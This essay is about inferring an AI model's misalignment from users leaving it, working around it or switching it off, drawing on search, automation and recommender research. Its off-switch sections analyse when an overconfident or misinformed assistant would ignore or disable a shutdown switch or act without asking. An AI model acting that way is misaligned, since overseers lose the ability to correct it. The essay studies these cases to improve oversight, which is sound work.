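# User workarounds and avoidance as evidence of misalignment in deployed assistants

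## Four ways users turn away from an assistant

A deployed assistant is an AI system in real use that answers, advises or acts for people, such as a chatbot, a coding agent, the summary at the top of a page of search results, or a program that recommends a diagnosis. Its objective is whatever its behaviour promotes, whether or not its makers intended that. Misalignment is a mismatch between that objective and the wants of the people the assistant should serve. Developers look for misalignment in tests they design. Users' behaviour offers another kind of evidence, because many people who dislike what an assistant does never complain. Instead, they leave, find a way round it, switch it off, or read its advice and do something else. Any recorded behaviour of this sort is an avoidance signal. However, people also turn away from assistants that have the right objective but are slow, clumsy or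 not very good.

A hypothetical assistant summarises meetings. Its makers trained it on ratings from people who read the summaries but had not attended the meetings, and these raters liked short summaries. So the assistant writes short summaries even when shortening them makes them less accurate. When somebody says "we ship on Friday if the security review clears", the assistant writes "Ship on Friday".

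That line misleads Dana, a project manager. She may stop opening the summaries, or turn the summariser off. She may keep using it but work around the fault, by announcing at the end of each meeting that the date depends on the review, or by pasting the transcript into a different chatbot. Or she may keep reading the summaries but plan her week from her own notes. Whichever she does, nobody at the company that makes the summariser has heard that it drops conditions.

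### What the logs record and what they miss

Disengagement means ending a session, using the assistant less or leaving it for good. It appears in a log as a last timestamp or a falling weekly count, and these can look the same whether the user was contented or annoyed. Search engineers met this problem long before chatbots. They had generally treated an abandoned query as a failure until Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009), in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*, pointed out that some results pages answer the question outright. For example, somebody who types "1 USD in GBP" reads the exchange rate and leaves. They called it good abandonment when a user leaves without further action because the page has already met the need.

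To estimate how often people abandon a search because the results page already answered them, Li and colleagues sampled abandoned queries from a week of Google's 2008 logs. They counted a query as abandoned if no click or further query followed within 24 hours, then judged from its wording alone whether an ideal results page could have answered it. The share that could have been answered ranged from 19% of abandoned queries on Japanese PCs to 55% on American phones. These figures are upper bounds and rest on the researchers' guesses about what people wanted, since the logs didn't record whether anyone's need was met. The researchers also checked the results pages Google had actually returned for the answerable queries, and judged that the page had clearly or possibly answered 56% of those on PCs and 70% of those on phones. Abandonment should be even more ambiguous with a chat assistant, which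 tries to answer everything on the page, because satisfied users and those who gave up both close the window after the last reply.

A workaround is an unofficial step that gets the user's task done despite the system. *Theory of Workarounds* (Alter, 2014) brings together a long history of research on workarounds in office software. In one of its examples, call-centre staff selling insurance had to fill in a form before the software would give them a price, so they typed in dummy data, and the log shows a complete form. In another, hotel employees whose company network blocked large attachments used the guest network instead, and the company system recorded nothing. Both patterns apply to the summariser. Dana's closing announcement goes into the transcript as ordinary speech and makes her look like a keen user, while her pasting of the transcript elsewhere leaves no record. Alter also notes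 that users must be able to imagine a workaround and carry it out, so a count of workarounds will tend to miss the users with the least skill or time.

People also work around systems that are right. Alter cites nursing homes where the ordering software blocked excessive doses of medication, and staff entered several smaller doses of the same drug to reach the full amount instead of consulting the pharmacist or physician. His theory traces workarounds to obstacles to doing the work and to conflicting goals, and he insists that it must also cover workarounds by people whose goals are totally aligned. Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk (2019), in *Conceptualizing Workarounds*, found that researchers have not always applied the word to the same phenomenon, so counts from different studies should be compared with care.

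Disablement, or switching off a feature or the whole assistant, leaves the clearest record of the four because it shows which setting changed, when, and on which account. The record doesn't show why, and it omits everyone who wanted the feature off but couldn't find the switch or lacked permission to use it. Research on cockpits and control rooms uses the related term disuse. In a 1997 review, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished use of automation from misuse (relying on it too much), disuse (neglecting or underusing it) and abuse (automating a function without due regard for the consequences for the people who must work with it). They wrote that disuse commonly results from false alarms, which designers make more likely when they ignore how rare the real event is.

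Suppose a monitor catches every real fault, raises a false alarm on only 1% of normal readings, and one reading in a thousand is a real fault. Out of 100,000 readings, 100 are faults, and about 1,000 of the remaining 99,900 set off the alarm, so about ten in eleven alarms are false. An operator may turn that monitor off because of the false alarms, even while sharing its designers' goals.

Quiet non-compliance is seeing the assistant's advice or output and not acting on it, without saying so. A log can show that the summary appeared on Dana's screen, but not that she then worked from a notebook. It may not even show that she read the summary, because a window can stay open unattended. The exception is a decision aid whose software also stores the final decision, since an analyst can then compare the recommendation with what the person did. Even then, a disagreement may be the person's mistake.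 *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001) noted in its review of earlier research that operators often underuse automated aids and also often rely on them too heavily.

The economist Albert Hirschman described the general problem in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who think a firm or institution has got worse can leave it (exit) or try to change it by complaining (voice). The firm can learn what went wrong from a complaint, but it learns little from an exit except that it has lost a customer. Disengagement and disablement are forms of exit. Workarounds and quiet non-compliance fit neither category well, because the user stays but doesn't complain. Both are probably more common where leaving is difficult, such as when an employer requires people to use the assistant.

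### A wrong objective and four other faults

Dana switched the summariser off because it shortens text at the expense of accuracy. Four of her colleagues switched theirs off in the same week, and the log has five identical entries.

| Fault | What happened | What would have kept the user |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong objective | The summariser cuts conditions to keep the summary short | Training it towards accuracy |
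| Weak ability | It aims at accuracy but confuses two speakers with similar voices | Better speech recognition |
| Poor interface | The summary is accurate, behind a second login in a folder nobody visits | Putting the summary in the calendar entry |
| High cost or delay | The summary is accurate and arrives the next morning | A faster or cheaper service |
| Unwanted help | The meeting is a weekly chat over coffee, and nobody wants minutes | Leaving the meeting alone |

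The last column gives the practical reason for separating these faults. A more capable model would help the colleague whose summaries mix up two speakers, but it would do little for Dana. It might even make things worse, since a model that writes better but is trained towards brevity will still leave out the condition, only in a smoother sentence.

The boundaries between these categories are blurry. The false alarms above could count as weak ability, because a better sensor would produce fewer of them. But somebody also chose the threshold, and so decided how many false alarms to accept for each fault caught. An operator who would have chosen differently disagrees about objectives. Unwanted help can also involve a disagreement about objectives. If a company puts a summariser into every meeting because it counts summaries produced, the colleague at the coffee chat is affected by that objective,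 though it may belong more to the company's managers than to the model. This is close to what Parasuraman and Riley meant by abuse, which they observed can promote disuse.

Avoidance can also follow a correct refusal, which is not a fault in the assistant. A user may ask for something dangerous, get a refusal and leave, and the nursing-home software produced workarounds in the same way. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found refusals in fewer than 3% of replies in two public collections of chatbot conversations. The rate hardly differed between replies that drew negative feedback and replies picked at random. Refusals therefore explain at most a small part of the dissatisfaction in those conversations, though this may not hold for products with stricter rules. The paper also checked for badly written requests. Requests that led to negative feedback were slightly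 worse than average in one collection but not in the other.

### Why product teams stopped relying on ratings

The obvious remedy is to ask users for explicit feedback, such as a thumbs up or down under a reply. Implicit feedback is evidence about satisfaction that an analyst infers from what users do or say in passing. Web search turned to implicit feedback more than twenty years ago. In a survey of the early work, *Implicit Feedback for Inferring User Preference* (2003), Kelly and Teevan explained that rating is extra work for users with no obvious benefit to them, whereas watching them search requires no extra effort from them and yields data in bulk. They added that implicit measures were generally thought to be less accurate.

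Chat assistants, like earlier systems, get few ratings. In *UXBench*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) counted negative signals in 40,000 sessions with a large Chinese assistant, from users who had agreed to share their logs. Users clicked the dislike button only 65 times, or about once every 600 sessions, but they repeated their previous request in 10,337 messages and rephrased it in 4,773. They also complained outright 199 times, and in 756 cases they sent the next message too soon to have read the reply, which the paper calls skimming. A team that looked only at the dislike button would have had very little data. Some of the repeated requests surely don't signal dissatisfaction, though, since a person who asks for a joke and then asks again may have liked the first one.

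Search researchers had already found how misleading such signals can be. *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* (Joachims, 2002) described three ranking methods that people judged to be of substantially different quality, yet the average position of clicked links was nearly the same for all three, between 6.0 and 6.3. Users scan the first few results and click the most promising, even when the whole list is poor. Joachims therefore treated clicks as comparisons between results. If a user clicks the first, third and seventh links, she has probably seen the ones she skipped, so the third looked better to her than the second, and the seventh better than the second, fourth, fifth and sixth. A later eye-tracking study, *Accurately interpreting clickthrough data as implicit feedback* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2005), supported this approach. It found that clicks were "informative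 but biased" and that the comparisons drawn from them were reasonably accurate on average.

Other behaviours did no better as absolute measures. Kelly and Teevan describe an experiment in which 75 students browsed the web and rated each page as they closed it. More time on the page and more total scrolling were associated with higher ratings, but the number of mouse clicks did not predict ratings. In a study of eight people reading newsgroups, saving or copying an article was unrelated to interest in it. This is surprising, and it suggests that we can't tell which behaviours mean approval without testing them. Hong and colleagues similarly note that people press the share button both to recommend a reply and to complain about it.

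Conversations are a richer source of evidence, since users often react to a reply in their next message. Liu and colleagues, following earlier work, sort negative reactions into four types: the user rephrases the request, says that the answer was wrong, says so and supplies a correction, or asks for something that was missing. But much dissatisfaction goes unstated. In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could detect dissatisfaction from the user's next message. They used 107 English conversations with ChatGPT in which the users themselves had marked the replies that dissatisfied them. About 18% of the messages followed a marked reply. On a scale where guessing scores 18 and perfect detection scores 100, the best methods reached about 33. In one missed case, a user who had asked for a short profile text for a watch shop replied only "SHORTER".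 Changes of subject caused false alarms, because people drop a topic when they are fed up and also when they have finished with it.

That test relies on the user's next message, so it misses anyone who leaves after a bad reply, and that could be a large group. Hong and colleagues examined 2,000 complaints and report that over 83% of the conversations ended right after the assistant answered the complaint badly. Without knowing how often conversations end after good answers, we can't tell how much of this the bad answers caused. Still, the users who left had complained first.

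Labelling rules add another weakness. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of what programmers type to a coding assistant, treats messages that only paste in a new error as impossible to judge and sets them aside. It also counts an apology in the assistant's next reply as a sign that the user was unhappy. That is sensible enough for a fixed model, but a new model that apologised less would appear to have happier users.

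Whether avoidance reveals a wrong objective depends on how much more often people turn away when the objective is wrong than when it is right and something else has failed. Avoidance may also stop being good evidence once developers train the system to reduce it. For example, the makers of the summariser could get fewer people to switch it off by putting the missing conditions back or by moving the switch somewhere harder to find.

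## When avoidance tells us something about the objective

Suppose a software company runs 1,000 AI features, and 100 of them have the wrong objective. Users avoid 60 of those 100, where "avoid" might mean that a third of the people who try a feature switch it off within a month. They also avoid 180 of the 900 features that have the right objective, because of other faults such as slowness. Of the 240 avoided features, 60 have the wrong objective, so learning that users avoid a feature raises the chance that its objective is wrong from 10% to 25%. The same calculation applies to any real case.

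Bayes' rule gives the same answer in a form that is easier to reuse. The likelihood ratio of a signal is how many times more probable the signal is if the objective is wrong than if it is right. Here it is 60% divided by 20%, or 3. The odds of a wrong objective start at 1 to 9, and multiplying them by this ratio gives 3 to 9, or a probability of 25%.

Users avoid 240 of the 1,000 features, but three quarters of those still have the right objective. A company that retrained all 240 towards a new objective would therefore be replacing the right one in 180 of them. It would also miss the 40 features that have the wrong objective among the 760 that users don't avoid (about 5%).

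The result also depends on how often people avoid features that have the right objective. If the company's servers slow down and users start to avoid half of the features with the right objective, while still avoiding 60% of those with the wrong one, the likelihood ratio falls to 1.2. An avoided feature then has only a 12% chance of having the wrong objective, even though far more people are switching features off. The starting probability matters too. If a team gave its feature only a 1% chance of having the wrong objective, the original ratio of 3 would raise that to 3%.

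### Adding a second sign

Now suppose the analyst notices that users of one avoided feature keep pasting their material into a rival chatbot. This happens with 40% of the features that have the wrong objective and 10% of those that have the right one, a likelihood ratio of 4. If avoidance and pasting are independent given the objective, the analyst can multiply the odds again, this time by 4. The odds rise from 1 to 3 to 4 to 3, and the probability that the feature has the wrong objective rises from 25% to 57%.

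Independence here means that, among features with the same objective, pasting is no more common for the avoided ones than for the rest. That is unlikely, because a slow feature drives people both to switch it off and to try a rival. In an extreme case, people paste only from features they also avoid. Pasting by itself still has a likelihood ratio of 4, since it occurs with 40 of the 100 features that have the wrong objective and 90 of the 900 others. But all 130 are among the 240 avoided features, so an avoided feature with pasting has the wrong objective with probability 40/130, or 31%, rather than the 57% that multiplying the likelihood ratios would give.

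*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) combines evidence from several kinds of behaviour by multiplying their likelihoods. This assumes that each signal is independent of the others given what the person wants, which will often be false for avoidance signals. Someone fed up with a slow assistant may rephrase, complain and leave within ten minutes, and an analyst who counts these as three separate signs will overstate the evidence, because all three come from the same frustration.

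A second sign besides avoidance helps most when ordinary faults could not have caused it. For the meeting summariser that drops conditions, somebody could compare fifty summaries with their transcripts and count the missing conditions. Slow servers, which also drive people away, would not cause those omissions.

### What else could the user have done?

So far the likelihood ratios have come from nowhere. Jeon and colleagues offer a general way to derive them, which they call reward-rational implicit choice. They treat whatever a person does as a choice from a set of options, often a set that nobody wrote down, and assume that she tends to pick the option that is better for her but sometimes slips. "Reward" is a number for how good an outcome is by her own standards. The probability that she picks option c from the set C is

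P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

Here r(c) is the reward of what the system does if she picks c, and the sum runs over every option c′ in C. The parameter β measures how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she picks at random, and when β is large she almost always picks the best option.

Suppose a person can either switch a robot off, which leaves it where it is for the rest of the task, or do nothing and let it finish what it was about to do. If she switches it off, that is evidence that she preferred stopping the robot to letting it finish.

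The same act can be stronger or weaker evidence depending on the options available. Suppose the summariser is worth −1 to Dana, the project manager, if it has the wrong objective and +1 if it has the right one. Suppose also that β is 1 and that we start again from a 10% chance that the objective is wrong. In one case, Dana can freely switch the summariser off and use her own notes, which is worth 0. In the other, her employer expects everyone to use it and she would have to ask her manager for permission to switch it off, which makes switching off worth −3.

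| Dana's options | She switches off if the objective is wrong | She switches off if it is right | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a wrong objective if she switches off | The same chance if she keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it, or switch it off freely | 73% | 27% | 2.7 | 23% | 4% |
| Keep it, or ask her manager for permission to switch it off | 12% | 2% | 6.6 | 42% | 9% |

Dana rarely switches off the summariser when doing so is difficult, but when she does, it is stronger evidence of misalignment than if it were easy. Her continued use is mildly reassuring when the summariser is easy to switch off and nearly worthless as evidence when it is difficult. If she had no way to switch it off, she would keep it whatever she thought of it, and the analyst would learn nothing.

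A good alternative makes avoidance weaker evidence of a wrong objective. Suppose Dana can move to a rival product worth +2. She then leaves 95% of the time if the summariser's objective is wrong and 73% of the time if it is right. The likelihood ratio is only 1.3, so her departure mainly shows that the rival is good.

The analyst has to guess which options the user was choosing among, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can make the inference worse. They suggest that the kind of feedback a person chooses is itself informative. Somebody who turns a robot off when she could have corrected it probably thought a correction was not enough. But this assumes she knew she could correct it. If the summariser has a setting for longer summaries and Dana never found it, an analyst might conclude that length was not her problem. The paper also cites experiments in which people rewarded or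 punished a robot according to how well it did compared with their expectations. An assistant might therefore lose users after a disappointing update even if they would still be better off using it.

A more basic limit is that r measures only the value of the outcome to Dana, so it can't distinguish between causes that are equally bad for her, such as the summariser cutting conditions to save space or confusing two speakers. In robotics, the system at least has a record of what it was about to do when the person intervened. A company that records the switch-off but doesn't keep the summary that came before it has lost the evidence it would need to tell the two causes apart.

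### When a system should let people overrule it

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses an assistant that aims to benefit a person but is uncertain what would benefit her. The assistant can act immediately without consulting her, switch itself off, which has a value of 0, or propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the assistant off.

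Suppose the assistant is considering moving one of Dana's meetings, and thinks the move has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to her and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the assistant waits, and Dana always judges correctly, she allows the good moves and blocks the bad ones, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The assistant gains 4 by letting her decide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with a perfectly rational person, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the assistant thinks the action could be good or bad.

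But Dana can make mistakes. If she misjudges 10% of good moves and 10% of bad ones, waiting is worth 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 10 = 5. At an error rate of 40% it is worth 2, the same as acting at once, and above that the assistant does better by ignoring her. When the possible gain and loss are the same size, as here, the break-even error rate equals the assistant's estimate of the chance that its plan is bad. So an assistant that is 95% sure of its plan gains from Dana's judgement only if she errs less than 5% of the time, and one that is completely sure gains nothing from it even if she never errs.

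Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that an overconfident system will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be of little use. They also gave a case in which ignoring the switch seems right: a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. Their model assumes that people err mostly when little is at stake, which is milder than assuming a flat error rate. They acknowledged that the game is also limited because the switch is the assistant's only source of information. With other sources, an assistant might gain by disabling the switch, finding out more, and then deciding for itself.

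Even a very small chance of a misleading answer can remove an assistant's incentive to ask. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) describes an assistant considering an expensive hotel for its user. It estimates that the booking is worth between −10 and +90 to her, with every value equally likely, so it is 90% sure that she would want it. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, while asking is worth 40.5 if her answer is always accurate. This advantage disappears once the chance of a misleading answer exceeds about 1.2%, and people mishear, change their minds and deceive themselves more often than that.

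One could reply that the assistant is right to book, given what it believes. Neth accepts this if the assistant's starting beliefs are reasonable, but points out that the off-switch approach was attractive because nobody would have to specify the user's preferences correctly in advance. If users sometimes send misleading signals, somebody has to get the starting beliefs right, which is presumably just as hard. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, similarly describes scenarios in which programmers' errors in the reward function remove the incentive to follow shutdown commands. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when people are only partly rational, a system will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain about what they want. Neth's hotel example shows that this uncertainty isn't sufficient.

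A product team has to make the same calculation when it reads logs. If the team is almost certain its feature helps people, it will attribute switch-offs to user error, and given its beliefs, that reasoning will be correct.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, compared a robot that follows every order with one that estimates what the person wants from the orders so far, then does what is best by that estimate. With an accurate model, the best robot of the second kind never does worse on average than the obedient one, and it does better when the person sometimes gives bad orders. But if its model leaves out something the person cares about, the robot obeys less than it should. Adding irrelevant considerations to the model makes it obey more.

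The summariser could fail in the same way. Suppose its makers model Dana as caring only about length and grammar, not accuracy. The model then can't explain why she reads a short, well-written summary and goes back to the transcript, so it treats her behaviour as noise. Milli and colleagues suggest a way to check for such gaps. A robot that uses one simple method of estimating preferences should follow nearly every first order it receives, so if it would often refuse first orders, its model is probably missing something. Similarly, if a product team's model of users can't explain a workaround, the team could treat that as a reason to revise the model.

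Disagreement can also come from what each side can see. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani et al., 2024) gives an example in which a user wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant has code that works on only one version, again with equal probability, and only the assistant knows which. Code that works has a payoff of +3 on version 1.0 and +5 on version 2.0. Code for 2.0 crashes a computer running 1.0, for a payoff of -5, while code for 1.0 fails on 2.0 without crashing it, for a payoff of -1.

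If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and accept on version 2.0, for an average of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs the code for 1.0 without asking and asks only about the code for 2.0. When the assistant always asks, half the code the user refuses would have worked, even though she is perfectly rational and shares the assistant's goal. An analyst who counted her refusals as disapproval of that goal would be wrong every time. Showing her which version the code was for would have prevented her from refusing code that worked.

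### More use with less benefit

In these models, people make occasional mistakes. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) instead considers people who regularly do more of something than they want to. Its example is a party guest who finishes a bowl of crisps. The host may conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping somebody will take it away.

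In their model an impulsive self and a deliberate self share control of a person who is looking at a stream of posts or videos. The deliberate self gets value v from each item while its interest lasts, and gives up W, the value of whatever else the person could be doing. After each item it still wants more with probability q. But each item also has a probability p of pulling the impulsive self straight on to the next one, whether or not the deliberate self has had enough. The authors call p "moreishness". On average,

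net benefit of a session = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

items per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Moreishness lengthens the session and lowers the benefit. With v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, the formulas give these results:

| Moreishness (p) | Items per session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.83 (exactly 5/6) | 10 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 (the person has quit) | 0 |

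A company that measures only session length will think its product is steadily improving until the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, sessions are longest exactly where the user's benefit reaches zero. In this case, avoidance reveals the problem only after the benefit has gone, and the people who leave are the ones who had been using the product most.

Longer sessions can also mean that users benefit more. If the company had instead made its content interesting for longer, by raising q from 0.8 to 0.89, sessions would also have grown from 5 items to 9, and the benefit from 5 to 9. The company couldn't tell this case from the row in the table where the benefit is 1 by looking at session length alone. In practice, how compelling content is and how valuable it is often change together, and the paper shows that benefit can then rise with use for a while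 before it falls.

The company in this model wants to help its users and goes wrong only because it mistakes what they do for what they want. The model assumes that people can estimate how much they gain from a typical visit, and that they leave when the estimate is negative. Someone who overestimates the gain would stay longer, and so would an addict, since moreishness is only part of addiction. The model fits a video feed better than a chatbot, where the user has to type something to continue. Still, a chatbot that ends each answer with a tempting offer to go on could have some of the same effect.

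If time spent is a poor measure of benefit, returns might be a better one. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, researchers at Meta, start from the idea that a gripping but worthless session may bring somebody back within hours, whereas a useful one makes her more likely to come back for much longer. They model the rate at which a user returns at time t as

λ(t) = μ + Σ [a · k₁ · e^(−k₁(t − s)) + b · k₂ · e^(−k₂(t − s))]

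The sum runs over her past sessions, each at its own time s. The constant μ is the rate at which she would visit anyway. Each session adds an impulsive pull, a, which fades at the fast rate k₁, and a benefit, b, which fades at the slower rate k₂. In the simulations, k₁ was 4 and k₂ was 1, so about 2% of the pull and 37% of the benefit remained after one unit of time.

Agarwal and colleagues proved that, given enough visits, a standard statistical method can recover the two parts separately if they fade at different rates. They then simulated users who followed the model and found that recommending items by estimated benefit served those users much better than recommending by engagement. These results show that the method works if people behave as the model assumes, but not whether people actually behave that way.

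The paper's method is weakest at handling habit. It excludes long-term addictive behaviour, in which people's visits may have little to do with how good their experience was. Use that an employer requires would mostly be included in the constant μ and would distort the estimates little. But a habit that grows a little with each session and fades slowly produces the same pattern of returns that the paper's model treats as benefit. Returns can also understate benefit, since a person whose tax question gets a complete answer may have no reason to come back until next year. So a company that selects a new AI model because more people return to it can't tell from that alone whether the AI model is more useful or more habit-forming.

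The proof also requires that what a user sees in a session doesn't depend on when she visited before. Many products break this condition, for instance by saving their most attractive offers for people who have been away for a while.

### Whose objective counts

Kleinberg and colleagues treat the deliberate self's preferences as the person's real ones. Most people would probably agree in the case of the crisps, but this is a judgement about which self's preferences count, and behaviour alone can't settle it. If someone sets a time limit on an app in the morning and gets round it at night, she has produced a workaround even though the limit was doing what she had asked.

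The question is harder when the people involved have different interests. Jeon and colleagues note that adapting a system to its users takes control away from its designers, which may be fine for a home robot but not for a self-driving car, whose designers may need to rule out some behaviour in advance. They add that most systems have several groups of stakeholders, and that how to combine their preferences ethically remains an open problem. The nursing-home staff who split a blocked dose into several smaller ones wanted the software to let them get on with their work, but the patients needed it to stop an overdose.

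When an assistant is right to refuse a request, users' avoidance can even be evidence that its objective is right. Suppose some people ask an assistant to help them write threats to a former partner. An assistant that protects third parties refuses, and 80% of these users leave. An assistant that aims only to please its users complies, and 10% leave. If the second objective is the wrong one, a departure is one eighth as likely under the wrong objective as under the right one, so it lowers the probability of a wrong objective from 10% to about 1%. When an assistant refuses a harmless request by mistake, a departure is instead evidence that the objective is wrong. A count that mixes the two kinds of refusal could rise or fall for reasons that have little to do with the objective, so an analyst has to look at what people were asking for. Approval can mislead in the same way, because some users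 praise an assistant for answers that they tricked it into giving.

The off-switch game leaves out third parties because its payoff includes only the user's benefit. Suppose an action is worth +10 to the user and −30 to a stranger. An assistant that asks the user first will get permission, leaving the two of them 20 worse off in total. The user can use the switch to protect herself from bad actions, but she will use it to protect the stranger only if she cares enough about him.

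Third parties also leave few traces in the logs. If Dana's company sends the summary to a client who then books a launch event for Friday, the missing condition hurts someone who has no account and so no settings to change.

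## Randomised experiments on avoidance and continued use

If people on the new version of an assistant switch it off more often than people on the old one, the new version may be worse, or the people who adopted it early may be harder to please. Random assignment deals with the second possibility, because the users who get the new version then differ from the others only by chance. If many more people in one group then switch the assistant off, the new version caused the difference.

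A randomised experiment may not show why users stop using an assistant. The makers of a meeting summariser could give half their users, chosen at random, a version that keeps the conditions stated in the meeting. They might find that 20% of these users switch it off within a month, compared with 30% of the others, so the new version would have prevented a third of the switch-offs. But it also writes longer summaries, and some users may simply have liked the extra detail. To find out whether missing conditions drive people away, the makers would need two versions that match in length and speed and differ only in the conditions, which experiments on real products rarely achieve.

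### Google Search with and without AI summaries

In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) tested AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google places on many of its results pages. They recruited 1,065 Americans who searched mainly with Google and browsed with Chrome, and paid them to keep a browser extension installed for two weeks. The extension randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. The first group, of 396 people, used Google as usual. For the second group, of 374, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up. For the third group, of 295, it sent every query to AI Mode, Google's chat-style search.

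About 42% of searches triggered an Overview. On those searches, people clicked through to outside websites 0.38 times per search when they saw the Overview and 0.61 times when the extension hid it. With the Overview, 72% of these searches led to no such click (zero-click searches), compared with 54% without it. On searches that triggered no Overview, the two groups clicked about equally often, as expected if the Overviews caused the difference.

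The groups then rated their experience from 1 to 5 in a survey. The click figures below cover all searches, including those that triggered no Overview.

| | Usual Google | Overviews hidden | AI Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside clicks per search | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Zero-click searches | 60% | 50% | 70% |
| Satisfaction with Google Search | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| Quality of information | 4.1 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
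| Ease of finding information | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.2 |

Hiding the Overviews changed what people did but had no measurable effect on how satisfied they were. The ratings don't support counting every zero-click search as a failure, which would imply that the Overviews had made Google much worse, or as good abandonment, which would imply that they had made it much better. Over 95% of people in both groups either noticed no change to their search page or weren't sure, so few of them could have complained about it.

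The survey may have missed small benefits. Agarwal told Seufert in an interview, *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, that people might not remember a slight gain in convenience two weeks later. He also pointed out that the same questions showed a large drop in the AI Mode group, so they could detect at least a large effect. His explanation is that people use whatever is at the top of the page, and are just as happy with links when there is no summary. The data fit this, since hiding an Overview lower down the page made no difference to clicks.

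The experiment was also too small to settle whether Overviews change how often people search. People who saw them averaged about 98 searches over the two weeks. People who didn't see them averaged about 5 fewer, with a margin of error of roughly 17, so the experiment could have missed a 10% change.

Agarwal and Sen revised the paper in June 2026, and the trade publication PPC Land reported nearly identical results, 0.37 clicks per search with the Overview and 0.62 without. The revision also covers a later stage in which the researchers swapped the two groups. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality*, clicks fell among the people who now saw Overviews and rose among those who no longer did. People were apparently responding to the page in front of them more than to a habit formed in the first two weeks. About 18% of visits ended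 within ten seconds in both groups, so the extra visits made without Overviews don't seem to have been cut short more often than the rest. This is evidence against Google's argument that Overviews mostly remove visits that people would have cut short anyway.

### Escaping from AI Mode

People in the AI Mode group left the experiment much faster than people in the other two groups. Some uninstalled the extension, and others installed a second one that added a short code to each search to make Google return a plain page of links. Agarwal and Sen counted either step as dropping out. They describe the attempts to get around AI Mode as numerous, but their April draft shows dropouts only as a curve and gives no separate counts for uninstalling and for using the second extension, nor a total for either.

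Because of this dropout, the researchers treat their other findings about AI Mode as exploratory. The people who disliked it most had probably left before the survey, so the average rating of 2.9 may be too high. The comparison of dropout between groups is still randomised, because the extension tracked everyone from the day they were assigned, including those who later left. It shows that being sent to AI Mode caused people to leave or find a way round it.

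Participants who uninstalled the extension within two weeks also lost a bonus payment. Giving up money, like Dana asking her manager for permission to switch off the summariser, is stronger evidence of dislike than a free click. Participants who used the second extension could keep the payment, because the bonus depended only on leaving the researchers' extension installed. But they had to know that such a tool existed, so they may have been more technically skilled than average.

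What they disliked is harder to establish. AI Mode differs from ordinary search in its layout, the length of its answers and its shortage of links, and the experimenters applied it to every search, whether or not it suited the task. PPC Land reports that 18% of searches in the other two groups were navigational, meaning that the person was trying to reach a particular website. Someone who types the name of their bank wants the login page, so even an excellent answer about the bank would be unwanted.

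A second experiment supports this explanation. According to Search Engine Journal's *People Aren't Leaving Google For AI. They're Using Both*, Wang, Gleason and colleagues (2026) also forced a group of Chrome users into AI Mode, this time for a week. Of the 309 people in that group who answered an open question, 47 said they had trouble reaching specific websites. One complained that when they entered a site, "it would tell me about the website instead."

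Wang and colleagues found no evidence that AI Mode made people drop out of their experiment, but it did change how they searched. They had averaged 4.0 search sessions a day, and AI Mode cut this by about 0.9, while the share of people who used Bing, DuckDuckGo or Yahoo rose by 11 percentage points. People in both experiments rated AI Mode poorly, but a researcher who measured only dropout would have found resistance in the other experiment and not in this one.

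Before the experiment, AI Mode accounted for 0.6% of these participants' searches, so the researchers replaced a tool people chose with one they rarely picked, which anyone might resent. People who take up AI Mode voluntarily may like it, and Google reported more than a billion monthly users in its first year. Some participants may also have distrusted AI from the start. In a large randomised experiment, Li and Aral (2025) found that Americans trusted AI search less than traditional search on average. Agarwal and Sen found similar levels of trust in AI-generated information across their three groups at the end, so AI Mode doesn't seem to have made the people who stayed more distrustful. Existing distrust could still have influenced who left.

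The resistance therefore shows that many people didn't want AI Mode to replace ordinary search for everything. Imposing that replacement anyway could be called a misalignment between the company and its users. But the experiments don't show that AI Mode pursues the wrong objective when it answers a question. An assistant with the right objective could provoke the same reaction if people had to go through it to reach their bank's website.

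### Sessions that end after a summary

Before these experiments, the best-known figures on AI Overviews came from observation. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analysed the browsing of 900 American adults during March 2025. These users ended their browsing session on 26% of results pages with an AI summary and 16% of pages without one. Publishers worried about the lost traffic, but users could equally have left because they had their answer or because they had given up.

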